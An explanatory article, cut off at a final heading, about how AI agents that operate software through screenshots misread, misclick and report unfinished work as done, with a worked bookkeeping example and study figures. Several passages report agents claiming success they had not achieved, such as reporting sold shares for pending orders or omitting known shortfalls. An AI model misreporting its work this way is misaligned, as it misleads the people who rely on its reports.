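# Errors of AI agents that operate software through the screen, and how people can review their work

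## How an AI agent operates software through its screen

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can also read images. Businesses use these agents for programs they can't conveniently automate another way, such as an old accounting package or a supplier's web portal. The agent can read the wrong column or press the wrong button, and then report that the work is done.

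Screen automation is decades old. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, describes Sikuli, an MIT system from 2009 that found buttons by searching the screen for a matching picture. General-purpose agents are much newer. AgentWiki, an online reference on AI agents, dates the first to October 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released a computer-use feature for its model Claude. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with an agent named Operator. Leading assistants now ordinarily include this ability. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announces a browser inside the company's desktop app and suggests using it to collect a month's invoices from a vendor portal. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, at the September 2026 launch, OpenAI promoted the model's ability to use the customer's computer.

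### The loop

Suppose a small firm asks its agent to enter a supplier bill for $1,240.50 in its accounting software. The bill comes from Northgate Supplies. The supplier list also holds Northgate Supply Co., which is a different company. The form has one box for the invoice date and another for the due date, and at the bottom it has two buttons, "Save draft" and "Save and pay". The agent works through the form by repeating one cycle:

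1. **Capture.** A program on the computer takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model along with the firm's instruction.
2. **Interpret.** The model works out what the picture shows: a new-bill form, with the supplier list open and two Northgates in it.
3. **Choose.** It settles on the next action, which is to select Northgate Supplies.
4. **Ground.** It turns that intention into an exact target, say the point 412 pixels from the left edge and 305 from the top.
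5. **Execute.** The program moves the pointer there and clicks.
6. **Capture again.** The program takes a new picture, and the model sees what changed.

Google, OpenAI's *Computer use* and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* all describe essentially this cycle to developers. The model only sends requests, such as a click, and an ordinary program carries them out. Google's newer models attach a short statement of intent to each request (for instance, that the click is meant to open the search box), so a reviewer can compare the stated intent with the click itself.

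Grounding requires an agent to find the right button, not just one with the right word on it. AI Engineer's guide describes a table with two rows, each with an "Edit" button. An agent that recognises "Edit" still has to work out which row to edit. The two Northgates pose the same problem, and a click on either one will work even if it is the wrong one.

Current agents often take several actions between screenshots. Claude can return a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot in one turn, and the typed text goes into whatever field the click selected. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write short scripts that operate the interface, so one request may fill in a whole form. This saves time, but a person watching for "Save and pay" may find that it is the last step in a group of actions already running. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation to require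 it before each action, not just before each turn.

The loop ends when the model sends a message instead of another action. The model therefore determines when the task ends, and nothing in the basic cycle checks whether the bill is right. Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results" and suggests instructing it to examine a new screenshot after every step. OpenAI shows developers a check that runs outside the model. In its sample task, an agent makes a visitor badge for someone named Mira, and the surrounding program then reads the page and stops with an error unless the finished badge has that name.

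### What the agent receives

A screenshot shows only what is visible on the screen. Fields further down the page are missing until the agent scrolls. Some drop-down menus belong to the operating system, so they never appear in a screenshot of the browser page. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes how an agent in this situation seems to be failing the task when it actually cannot see the menu. Detail is also lost when a program shrinks the screenshot to fit the model's limits. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a high-resolution display may be only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280-by-720 image. Many agents can zoom in on a region to see the lost detail, but they may not do so.

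Many agents also read the accessibility tree, a text list of a window's controls with their names and roles. Browsers and operating systems produce it for screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. In the format that Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documents, the bill form might look like this:

```
combobox "Supplier" [ref_11]
textbox "Invoice date" [ref_12]
textbox "Due date" [ref_13]
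textbox "Amount" [ref_14]
button "Save draft" [ref_15]
button "Save and pay" [ref_16]
```

The agent can now ask for a click on ref_15 without giving screen coordinates, and the reference still works if the layout shifts a little. But the quality of the list depends on the labels that the software's makers supplied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined a 2024 collection of Android screens and found that about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For controls that take input, such as text fields and checkboxes, the share was about 73%. Those are phone apps, and accounting software may have more or fewer missing labels. Without labels, the second and third lines above would both read "textbox", and nothing in them would distinguish the invoice date from the due date.

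Anthropic lists other gaps in the tree, including remote-desktop windows, pages that draw their own graphics, very long lists and frames embedded from other sites. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) reports that a flattened tree also doesn't mark which controls belong to an open pop-up and which are inaccessible behind it. The same paper still found substantially higher task success with the tree than with screenshots.

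On web pages, an agent can also read the page's underlying code. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls the raw code impractical for realistic web applications because there is so much of it. The code can also omit words that appear only inside an image.

Designers therefore tend to mix these inputs. Anthropic advises using the tree where a web page has a usable one and screenshots elsewhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for agents that spans desktop, web and phone, uses only screenshots for its main results because not every application exposes clean structure and the quality of the tree varies by platform. What an agent can see thus depends on both the product and the software it is operating.

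None of these inputs proves that the software has saved anything. A box can contain $1,240.50 before the record exists, and the picture, the tree and the page code will all show that amount. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a combination of many inputs can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. To check whether the bill was saved, a person or program has to reopen the record.

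### How small error rates add up

Each round of looking, choosing and acting is one step. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeding with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that every step succeeds is *p*ⁿ. Say that one bill takes 20 steps and a month's pile of 15 bills takes 300:

| Success rate per step | One bill (20 steps) | Fifteen bills (300 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 5% |
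| 0.999 | 98% | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 97% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will usually process a single bill correctly. Over a pile of bills that takes 300 steps, it would make three errors on average and finish without any about one time in twenty. To complete all 300 steps without an error 95% of the time, it would have to make only about one mistake in 5,800 steps.

A single task can realistically take an AI agent 300 steps. The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 office and professional tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the earlier edition of the test.

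The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord called the evidence for this pattern only suggestive and offered the pattern as a baseline for measuring departures.

Real agents do depart from it, for two reasons: they repair some of their errors, and their errors cluster.

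The formula is too pessimistic because agents can repair their mistakes. If the agent picks the wrong Northgate, sees the name in the next screenshot and changes it, the task can still succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without repair, about 5% of runs are in a clean state after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of fixing an outstanding error, the figure rises to about 60%. The inputs are illustrative, but the model shows that an agent's rate of repair can matter as much as its rate of error. Actual agents seem to put little effort into repair. Those in *OSWORLD 2.0* used less than 7% of their budget to detect and repair their own mistakes.

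Errors can also cluster. An agent that has filed one bill under the wrong Northgate may file the next four there too, because its record of the work shows that choice as settled. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a wrong ID spreading this way until the output is internally consistent but wrong. Measurements of success on longer tasks are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% expected if errors were independent. Yet the average across all ten models in that experiment fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, above the roughly 34% expected on the same assumption.

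Even when clustering leaves the average error rate unchanged, more runs have no errors and the bad runs have many. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes roughly this pattern, in which runs either go fine or derail badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which. For the firm, an average of three errors a month could mean four months with none and then a month with fifteen, so a clean spot check in June is weaker evidence about July than it seems.

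Early mistakes do the most damage because later steps build on them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks because an early error is rarely caught or reversed, not because they err more often. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that, in the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and many of the agents were not working through a screen. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch their errors in successful ones.

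### Silent errors and consequential actions

If the agent types letters into the amount box, the software will probably reject the form and show an error message in the next screenshot. If the agent wrongly chooses Northgate Supply Co., no error message appears, because that is a valid supplier. The form saves, and the agent reports that it has entered the bill. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result that raises no error message and that the agent reports as success. Putting the due date in the invoice-date box can also cause a silent error, and it may move the expense into another month's accounts. The amount will still be $1,240.50, so a person who checks only the amount will find nothing wrong.

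A consequential action is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a filing, a deletion or a message sent outside the firm. Clicking "Save and pay" is consequential and clicking "Save draft" is not, though both take the same kind of click and the buttons may be a few pixels apart. Chen and colleagues point out that a click, the simplest action an agent has, can still confirm something destructive. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent stop and ask immediately before it confirms a financial transaction, deletes data or submits anything to a third party. Google advises against using its tool for actions where serious errors cannot be corrected.

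An error does the most harm when it is silent and part of a consequential action. If the agent saves a draft bill under the wrong supplier, someone can fix it in a minute once they notice. If it clicks "Save and pay", $1,240.50 goes to the wrong company and Northgate Supplies goes unpaid, while the agent's report and the firm's books both show the bill as entered and settled. The first sign of the error may be a reminder from Northgate.

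### Where to put the safeguard

There are four broad views on how to guard against this:

- Better models will soon make most review unnecessary.
- A person should approve each consequential action before the agent takes it.
- The agent should be free to work, and someone should then compare the results with records it did not produce, such as the bank statement.
- Software should do the checking automatically, or the agent should skip the screen and send the data to the accounting program directly.

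A firm can combine these views, but its time is limited and they differ on where that time is most useful. Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact: how often agents make mistakes in financial work, and how well people catch those mistakes. If agents almost never chose a wrong supplier, a person who checked for one would have little to add. A prompt before "Save and pay" protects very little if people press "approve" without reading.

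## How agents misread screens, hit wrong controls and mistake labels

When an agent gets the Northgate bill wrong, it may have misread the page, clicked in the wrong place, misunderstood a label or assumed that a click had worked. A reviewer needs to tell these mistakes apart because they leave different evidence. The next screenshot usually shows that a click missed its button, but a wrong date looks the same as a right one if the form accepted it.

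### Misread text and figures

An agent can misread characters or read the right characters from the wrong place. In a shrunken screenshot, it may mistake a 3 for an 8. None of the failure studies below counts misread digits separately, so they give no rate for this error. In the closest documented case, from *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026), an agent put a formula under "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned", and a spreadsheet accepts a formula in either column.

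Agents can also enter text incorrectly. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* that a desktop agent called Clevrr-Computer dropped spaces when it typed quickly.

To find a misread amount, a reviewer has to compare what the agent typed with the original document. If the log holds both the typed amount and a picture of the supplier's bill, the reviewer can see that the agent entered $1,420.50 instead of $1,240.50. Someone who looks only at the finished entry has no reason to doubt it.

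### A stale or partial view

An agent acts on what its last screen capture contained. Shao and colleagues describe a web agent called SeeAct that needed a table column named "topics", which a person would find by scrolling sideways. The agent received only the visible part of the table, repeatedly concluded that nothing matched, and stopped. An agent looking for Northgate Supplies may instead select Northgate Supply Co. if only the second name is visible in the supplier list. That mistake is harder to notice than stopping.

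The software around the model can also give it wrong information about the screen. Clevrr-Computer always told its model that the screen measured 1920 by 1080 pixels, so on displays of other sizes the model worked out positions for the wrong screen size. Another system, cua, reported that a key press had succeeded before the computer had finished redrawing the window, so the next screenshot showed the old state and the agent planned from it. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists a related error, in which the agent aims at a "ghost" element that was on an earlier screen but is no longer there.

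Even a fresh, complete screenshot can leave out the state of the controls it shows. *Tactile* (2026) points out that a picture usually doesn't establish whether a control is enabled, selected or focused. The focused control receives whatever the agent types next. If the invoice-date box still has the focus when the agent types the due date, the date goes into the wrong box.

When an agent acts on an outdated screenshot, the log shows a mismatch between consecutive screenshots, such as a pop-up that first appears just after the click it blocked. When the agent sees only part of a page, the only sign in the log may be that it never scrolled.

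### Clicks that miss

Sometimes an agent picks the right control but misses it when clicking. In one example from Choi and colleagues, an agent had to play a video stream in the media player VLC. It reached the correct dialog, misclicked the Play button and treated the task as finished. Small inconsistencies in an agent's code can also cause misses. Shao and colleagues found that two parts of UI-TARS-desktop, a desktop agent, rounded coordinates differently, which could shift a click by a pixel.

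In another failure of the same program, the agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked the send button at the correct position. Its own transparent status window was on top of the button and received the click, so the message was not sent.

*Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and university researchers, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on nearly 200 work, web and gaming tasks on a Windows machine. The analysis of failures suggests that a relatively small set of complex, infrequent interactions accounts for a disproportionate share of them. Dragging and drawing failed far more often than simple clicking. The researchers suspect that models have seen too few examples of these actions in training.

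One test covered 206 actions across five kinds of content. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.5% of the table tasks, such as selecting a cell, but on 43.8% of the tasks with running text, such as highlighting a passage. The groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results are fairly good news for bookkeeping, because entering a bill mostly takes clicks and typing. The risk rises when the agent has to drag a file into an upload box or select part of a paragraph.

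A miss usually leaves a visible trace, since the screen stays the same or something unexpected opens.

### The wrong one of two similar items

An agent can also click exactly where it aimed and still select the wrong item. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built copies of seven consumer websites and ran 519 tasks twice, once normally and once with a planted fault that a competent user could work around. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value five-star home product between $50 and $100, and the researchers had added near-identical listings with the same rating. The agent sorted by rating and ordered the first result without comparing the others. It was the wrong product, and the agent reported it as the highest-rated.

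Six of the nine main agents in this experiment, including the one that placed that order, read the page as text, so blurry screenshots can't explain their mistakes. The success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points when a look-alike was the only fault, compared with 51.5 points when the only fault was an action that silently failed. The researchers didn't assign tasks to these groups at random, so the comparison only suggests that look-alikes do less harm.

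When an agent selects the wrong supplier, the log looks normal. Every click works, and the screenshot shows "Northgate Supply Co." A reviewer will notice the mistake only by comparing that name with the one on the supplier's bill, and even then the two names are easy to confuse.

### Labels and defaults

Software often gives ordinary words narrower meanings. Northgate's document is headed "Invoice", but many accounting programs use "invoice" for what a firm sends its customers and "bill" for what it receives from suppliers. An agent that relies on the everyday meaning may open a new sales invoice and record $1,240.50 as income.

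Yin and colleagues observed a similar mistake on a copy of a share-trading site. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell one holding and buy another with the proceeds. The site marked both orders "pending", which in trading means that no shares have changed hands yet. The agent nevertheless reported that it had sold all 92 shares of the first holding.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by an agent that worked through commands instead of the screen. The agent was asked to change "Default Sample Format" in the audio editor Audacity, but it chose a setting with a similar name and left the right one unchanged.

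An agent can make mistakes in one program by following procedures it learned from another. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent for three weeks in their everyday desktop work. Commands that succeeded in Word sometimes failed in OneNote because the agent applied Word's procedures there. GPT-5, the OpenAI model that participants used, relied on learned procedures in 17.1% of its unsuccessful attempts. This is the closest figure in these studies to a rate for misunderstood labels, but it also includes navigation mistakes.

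The agents also fell back on defaults. When participants asked for custom page margins, the agent sometimes chose "Normal" or "Narrow" from the menu. Such choices occurred in 11.4% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts. On a bill form, the likely default is today's date in the invoice-date box. If the agent wrongly leaves that date in place, the log contains no click or keystroke for the field, so a reviewer who only replays the agent's actions won't see the error. The reviewer also has to check the fields the agent never touched.

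Stronger models may not be less prone to relying on learned procedures and defaults. GPT-5 had the fewest unsuccessful attempts of the five models that Kodandaram and colleagues compared, but it relied on learned procedures in 102 attempts and fell back on defaults in 68. The other four models averaged about 58 and 40, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 ran on participants' own computers during the study, while the other models repeated the commands later in freshly opened programs.

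### Actions that changed nothing

An agent may do everything right until the end, then take an action that has no effect and treat the job as finished. In the blind-users study, the agent was asked to save a Word file as a PDF. It opened the export option and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an agent working on the screen correctly created three labels in an Audacity project, went through an export dialog and stopped, but no text file had been exported.

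The software that carries out the clicks can be part of the cause. Shao and colleagues found that Skyvern, a browser agent, marked actions as completed as soon as it issued them, without checking the page again.

In 504 runs of an experiment by Yin and colleagues, the website returned a success response for at least one action but saved nothing. The agents failed 70% of those runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a return on a copy of Amazon, received the false confirmation and finished at step five without checking the order's status. Some of these runs would have failed anyway, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites. The experiment doesn't measure how often real websites produce this fault.

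People coped better than the agents with the planted faults overall. Human success at the first attempt fell by 10.0 points on a sample of 140 tasks, while the six text-reading agents lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points on the full set.

The last screenshot of such a run may carry a "Saved" message, just as a successful run's would.

### A four-part taxonomy

Choi and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which the agent went wrong. The right-hand column applies their categories to the Northgate bill:

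| Category | Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | Planning | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or what counts as success | It pays a bill that it should only have entered |
| Visual state misunderstanding | Perception | The agent misreads the current screen | It takes the due-date box to be selected when the invoice-date box is |
| Hidden operation blindness | Finding the available actions | The agent doesn't find a command behind a menu, dialog or shortcut | It never opens the menu that holds the tax settings |
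| Grounding error | Execution | The agent aims at the right control and misses | It aims at "Save draft" and hits "Save and pay" |

Reviewers can't tell from a click alone whether a failure is a grounding error or a misunderstanding. Choi and colleagues call a failure a grounding error only if the agent named the correct target in its written reasoning. If the agent named some other target, they count the failure as cognitive or as a misreading of the screen.

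Suppose an agent wrongly clicks "Save and pay". If it had written that it was about to save a draft, it hit the wrong control, but if it had written that it was about to pay the bill, it misunderstood its task. The screenshots would be the same either way, so a firm that wants to know why the payment went out has to keep the agent's stated intentions as well. Diagnosing the error this way assumes that the written reasoning accurately describes what the model was trying to do.

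The mix of failures depends heavily on the software. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on OSWorld, the earlier edition of the desktop test *OSWORLD 2.0*. The rates were 82.6% for cognitive failure, 73.1% for visual misunderstanding, 67.1% for hidden operation blindness and 27.5% for grounding error. On WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small click targets, grounding error was higher, at 70.0%, and hidden operation blindness was lower, at 8.0%.

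An AI model assigned these labels and could give a task more than one, so the percentages overlap. The agent completed only 18.3% of the OSWorld tasks and 2% of the WebForge ones, so the label percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. But the contrast between buried menus on the desktop and crowded buttons on the web probably holds for other agents too.

Giving the agent full screenshots from similar past work slightly reduced visual misunderstanding on OSWorld, to 69.6%, but raised hidden operation blindness to 78.8% and grounding error to 36.1%. A system that supplied small crops around the relevant control, and also detected errors and retrieved examples of recovery, reduced all four types of error.

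### Faults in the software around the model

Shao and colleagues studied the programs that connect a model to the screen. They chose 40 open-source agent programs for the web, desktop and phone, using the versions from 1 January 2026, and gathered about 2,000 issue reports. Keyword filters, an AI classifier and a manual review narrowed these to 208 candidates. For reports that developers had already closed, the researchers examined the discussion and the fix. From the open reports, they built 62 test tasks and ran each one 20 times. They confirmed 99 defects in this way. They then searched for each defect in the other 39 programs and counted every case they could reproduce, bringing the total to 335 failures.

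Three of the authors independently assigned each failure to one of 11 patterns, with 95% initial agreement, and a fourth helped to settle disputes. The patterns follow the agent's cycle of work:

| Phase | Failures |
|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 |
| Preparing and choosing the next step | 104 |
| Carrying out the action | 82 |
| Reporting the result back | 61 |

In 119 of the 335 failures, the program behaved wrongly without stopping, so a user might see no sign of trouble.

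All 88 observation failures happened because the program gave the model information about the screen without checking that it matched the live window where the click would land. Some of that information was missing or described something that wasn't there. For example, a phone agent called AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen where it had detected only 66 elements. Some pointed to the wrong target, as when an agent confused taskbar icons with browser launchers. In other cases the program passed on an old or partial view, such as the table without the column that had scrolled off the screen.

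These counts don't measure how often agents fail in use. The study searched other programs for known mistakes, which favours those that are easiest to recognise. Most of the programs were less than a year old, and a mature commercial product may have fixed many of these defects. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a better model alone would remove such errors. If the agent's software reports the wrong screen size, the model can't correct for it unless it detects that its clicks are missing their targets.

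### Where failed runs break down

Zhou and colleagues examined whole runs in which GPT-5.4 attempted their 440 desktop tasks through the screen. It completed 59.1% of them. They drew 80 of the failed runs at random and classified them by hand. In 61.3% of these, the agent failed to carry out the workflow: it took steps in the wrong order, skipped a confirmation or stopped early. In the other 38.7%, it failed to find the right control or navigate to it.

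The split is rough because the researchers gave each run a single label. They warn that the categories overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the workflow. They also counted failures to check the result, like the missing Audacity export, under whichever category the run otherwise fitted.

Few of the failures seem to come from not knowing the steps. When the researchers rewrote 176 tasks with explicit instructions about menus, dialogs and saving, GPT-5.4 worked about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. This suggests that a small firm that writes a detailed procedure for its agent may save time without making the entries much more reliable.

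*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a broadly similar pattern from another manual analysis of one agent's failures. Limited knowledge or poor planning caused 37% of them, and declaring success without checking caused 30.4%. The remaining third came from misplaced clicks, repeated actions and other errors.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found that turning intentions into exact actions was the most important source of error in GPT-5.4's work tasks. Some of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed drag as a grounding problem, while Zhou and colleagues, who use only two categories, might code it as a workflow that went wrong. The tasks also differ. It seems safe to say that agents fail in both ways, but not that either accounts for a fixed share of errors.

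In the study of blind users, participants issued 1,258 commands for ordinary work in 12 programs. GPT-5, which had access to both the screenshot and a list of controls, fully completed 52.5% of them. Of the 597 unsuccessful attempts, 24.6% involved an action that the current screen did not support, such as clicking a control that did not exist. In 21.4%, the attempt involved a control that the agent could reach only through a menu or dialog. In one case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. In 10.2% of the unsuccessful attempts, the agent lost track of earlier context. For example, it created a new Excel sheet and then could not identify the sheet it had come from. These percentages overlap because the researchers recorded every kind of breakdown that applied to an attempt.

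In the 431 attempts that GPT-5 partly completed, it finished 68.3% of the required steps on average. In about a fifth of these, it failed to meet one of the user's conditions, for instance by changing the font to Arial but not the size to 14. Such work can look finished, especially to an owner who leaves the agent unattended and reads only its report. The study offers little direct evidence about bookkeeping, though, because some participants avoided banking and other sensitive tasks.

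### What a reviewer can see in a screenshot

Suppose a reviewer has only the last screenshot of the Northgate bill. Whether they can catch an error depends on its cause:

| What went wrong | What the screenshot shows | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The click on "Save draft" missed | A form that is still open | The screenshot |
| The agent typed $1,420.50 | A plausible amount | The supplier's bill |
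| The agent left today's date as the invoice date | A valid date | The supplier's bill |
| The program displayed "Saved" but stored nothing | A success message | The record, reopened |
| The agent filed goods for resale under "Supplies" | A valid category | Knowledge of why the firm bought the goods |

A screenshot shows when an agent has failed to operate the interface, such as when it missed a button, was blocked by a dialog or left a form half-filled. Even someone who doesn't know the firm can spot these errors. Catching a wrong amount or date requires comparing it with the source document, which a careful assistant or a second program could do.

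The "Supplies" error is harder to catch because the picture accurately shows a wrong entry, so a sharper image would not help. In bookkeeping, "supplies" usually means things a firm uses up, such as printer paper, while goods for resale belong under stock or cost of sales. The supplier's name makes the mistake look sensible, and the bill may not show which category is right, since a firm could buy the same boxes of paper to use or to sell. The reviewer has to know why the firm bought the goods and what the category means in its accounts.

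## The case that better models will make most review unnecessary

On this view, the errors described above are temporary. Models improve every few months, people make mistakes at the same work, and a person's checking time will soon cost more than the mistakes it prevents. A firm should then review only a few unusual bills instead of every bill its agent enters.

Some observers think computer use by AI agents is nearly solved. In *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026), the education consultant Furze discusses the September models from Anthropic and OpenAI and concludes that computer use has "for the most part, been solved". Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, makes the claim for a narrower kind of work in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises customers that they can delegate with greater confidence.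 It says its goal is models that stay within their authorised scope so reliably that its monitoring never has to step in. But OpenAI doesn't fully hold the view that better models will make most review unnecessary, since it still tells developers to have an agent ask before it makes a payment.

### Finding the right control

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding by giving the model a dense screenshot of a professional program and asking it to locate one control. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found 92.7% of the targets, compared with 76.9% for the company's earlier flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of misses fell by about two-thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%.

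A bill form is much less crowded than the screens in the test, so an agent may miss fewer than one button in fourteen there. In ordinary work it can also see that a click missed and try again. But the test specifies which control to find, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would confuse Northgate Supplies with Northgate Supply Co. Misclicks are declining fastest, and they were already the easiest errors for a reviewer to see.

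### Short office tasks

OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, tests AI agents on short tasks on a Linux computer, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median task takes six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands. A program checks the final state of the machine.

Models have passed the human score on this test. DevStyler reports OpenAI's figures of 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, compared with 72.4% for people. By June, R&D World (2026) listed 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5.

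The human score is a low bar, though. It comes from college students, some of whom had probably never used the programs, and Epoch AI suspects that broken tasks and ambiguous instructions caused some of their failures. An experienced bookkeeper might do much better. Epoch AI also found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone and replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%, so a high score may partly reflect programming skill.

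Artificial Analysis tested agents on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. The agents got only screenshots, with no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each averaged 98%, and most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9% and Terra 99.6%. Five models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

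This is the best evidence that better models will make most review unnecessary, because the tasks resemble ordinary office work and the agent can use only the screen. However, Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of their lost points. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Better models make fewer errors, but they may leave a larger share of them unreported.

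### How often people make the same mistakes

An agent doesn't need to be perfect to replace a person, because people make errors too. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza and colleagues pooled results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. When people keyed data once, they got about 0.29% of fields wrong. Keying everything twice and comparing the two versions lowered the rate to 0.14%. When staff had to find the values in medical records themselves, they got 6.57% wrong.

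The Northgate bill form has four fields. At an error rate of 0.29% per field, a person would make at least one error in about 1.2% of bills. Over a month of 15 bills, or 60 fields, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9971⁶⁰, or about 16%.

That probably makes the person look more accurate than they are. Someone entering a bill has to find the right date on the document and match the supplier to a list, which is partly the same kind of work as searching medical records. But medical records are messier than invoices, so the human error rate for bookkeeping plausibly lies between 0.29% and 6.57%. The top agents lost between zero and 0.5% of the points on those 50 office tasks. Points and fields are different units, but it would be hard to argue from these numbers that a person enters the data more accurately.

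An agent that makes errors at the rate of a good clerk still needs about as much checking as the clerk does. Clinical researchers keyed data twice to catch human errors, and firms compare their books with the bank statement for the same reason.

### Work that takes an hour or more

Scores are much lower on long tasks. In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent has to file an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, extract the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank's website, and respond to a new email that changes the job partway through. It also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it. *OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 tasks, with 31 websites built for them and a simulated user that can answer questions.

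A task has about 27 checks on average. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check, and the partial score is the average share of checks passed per task. An agent that enters a bill with the right supplier, amount and dates but the wrong category might earn 80% partial credit and no strict credit.

Confusing partial scores with strict completion makes agents look far more independent than they are. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took a score of 73% for an agent called Sai to mean that it could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention, but that was a partial score. Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, lists Sai's strict completion rate as 28.25%. These figures imply that Sai earned about 62% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete, since (0.73 − 0.2825) ÷ 0.7175 ≈ 0.62. Someone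 would have to check the work on those tasks to find which parts were wrong.

Strict completion has nevertheless risen quickly since the June 2026 paper:

| Model | Who ran the test | Strict completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% |
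| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% |

The last figure is not comparable with the others. The others were also measured under differing test conditions, and the benchmark's makers have revised its tasks and grading since June, so the table gives only a rough idea of the pace of improvement.

Some developers publish only partial scores, on a subset of tasks that run without internet access. On the August version of that subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 69.2% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6%. Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces better computer use.

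Most of the failures in the June paper came from agents forgetting stated constraints, missing information that arrived during the task, guessing when they could have asked the user, or skipping verification, and had little to do with clicking. On the longest workflows, strict completion rates fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high. Allowing more steps didn't necessarily help, as GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

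People who hold this view can reply that a small firm doesn't have to assign work in such large pieces. It can give the agent one bill at a time, which is much closer to the short office tasks. This reply is fair for data entry but weaker for closing the month's accounts, where one step depends on the results of many others. Research, education and creative production also make up over 40% of the benchmark, so it isn't mainly about bookkeeping.

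### Errors in the tests

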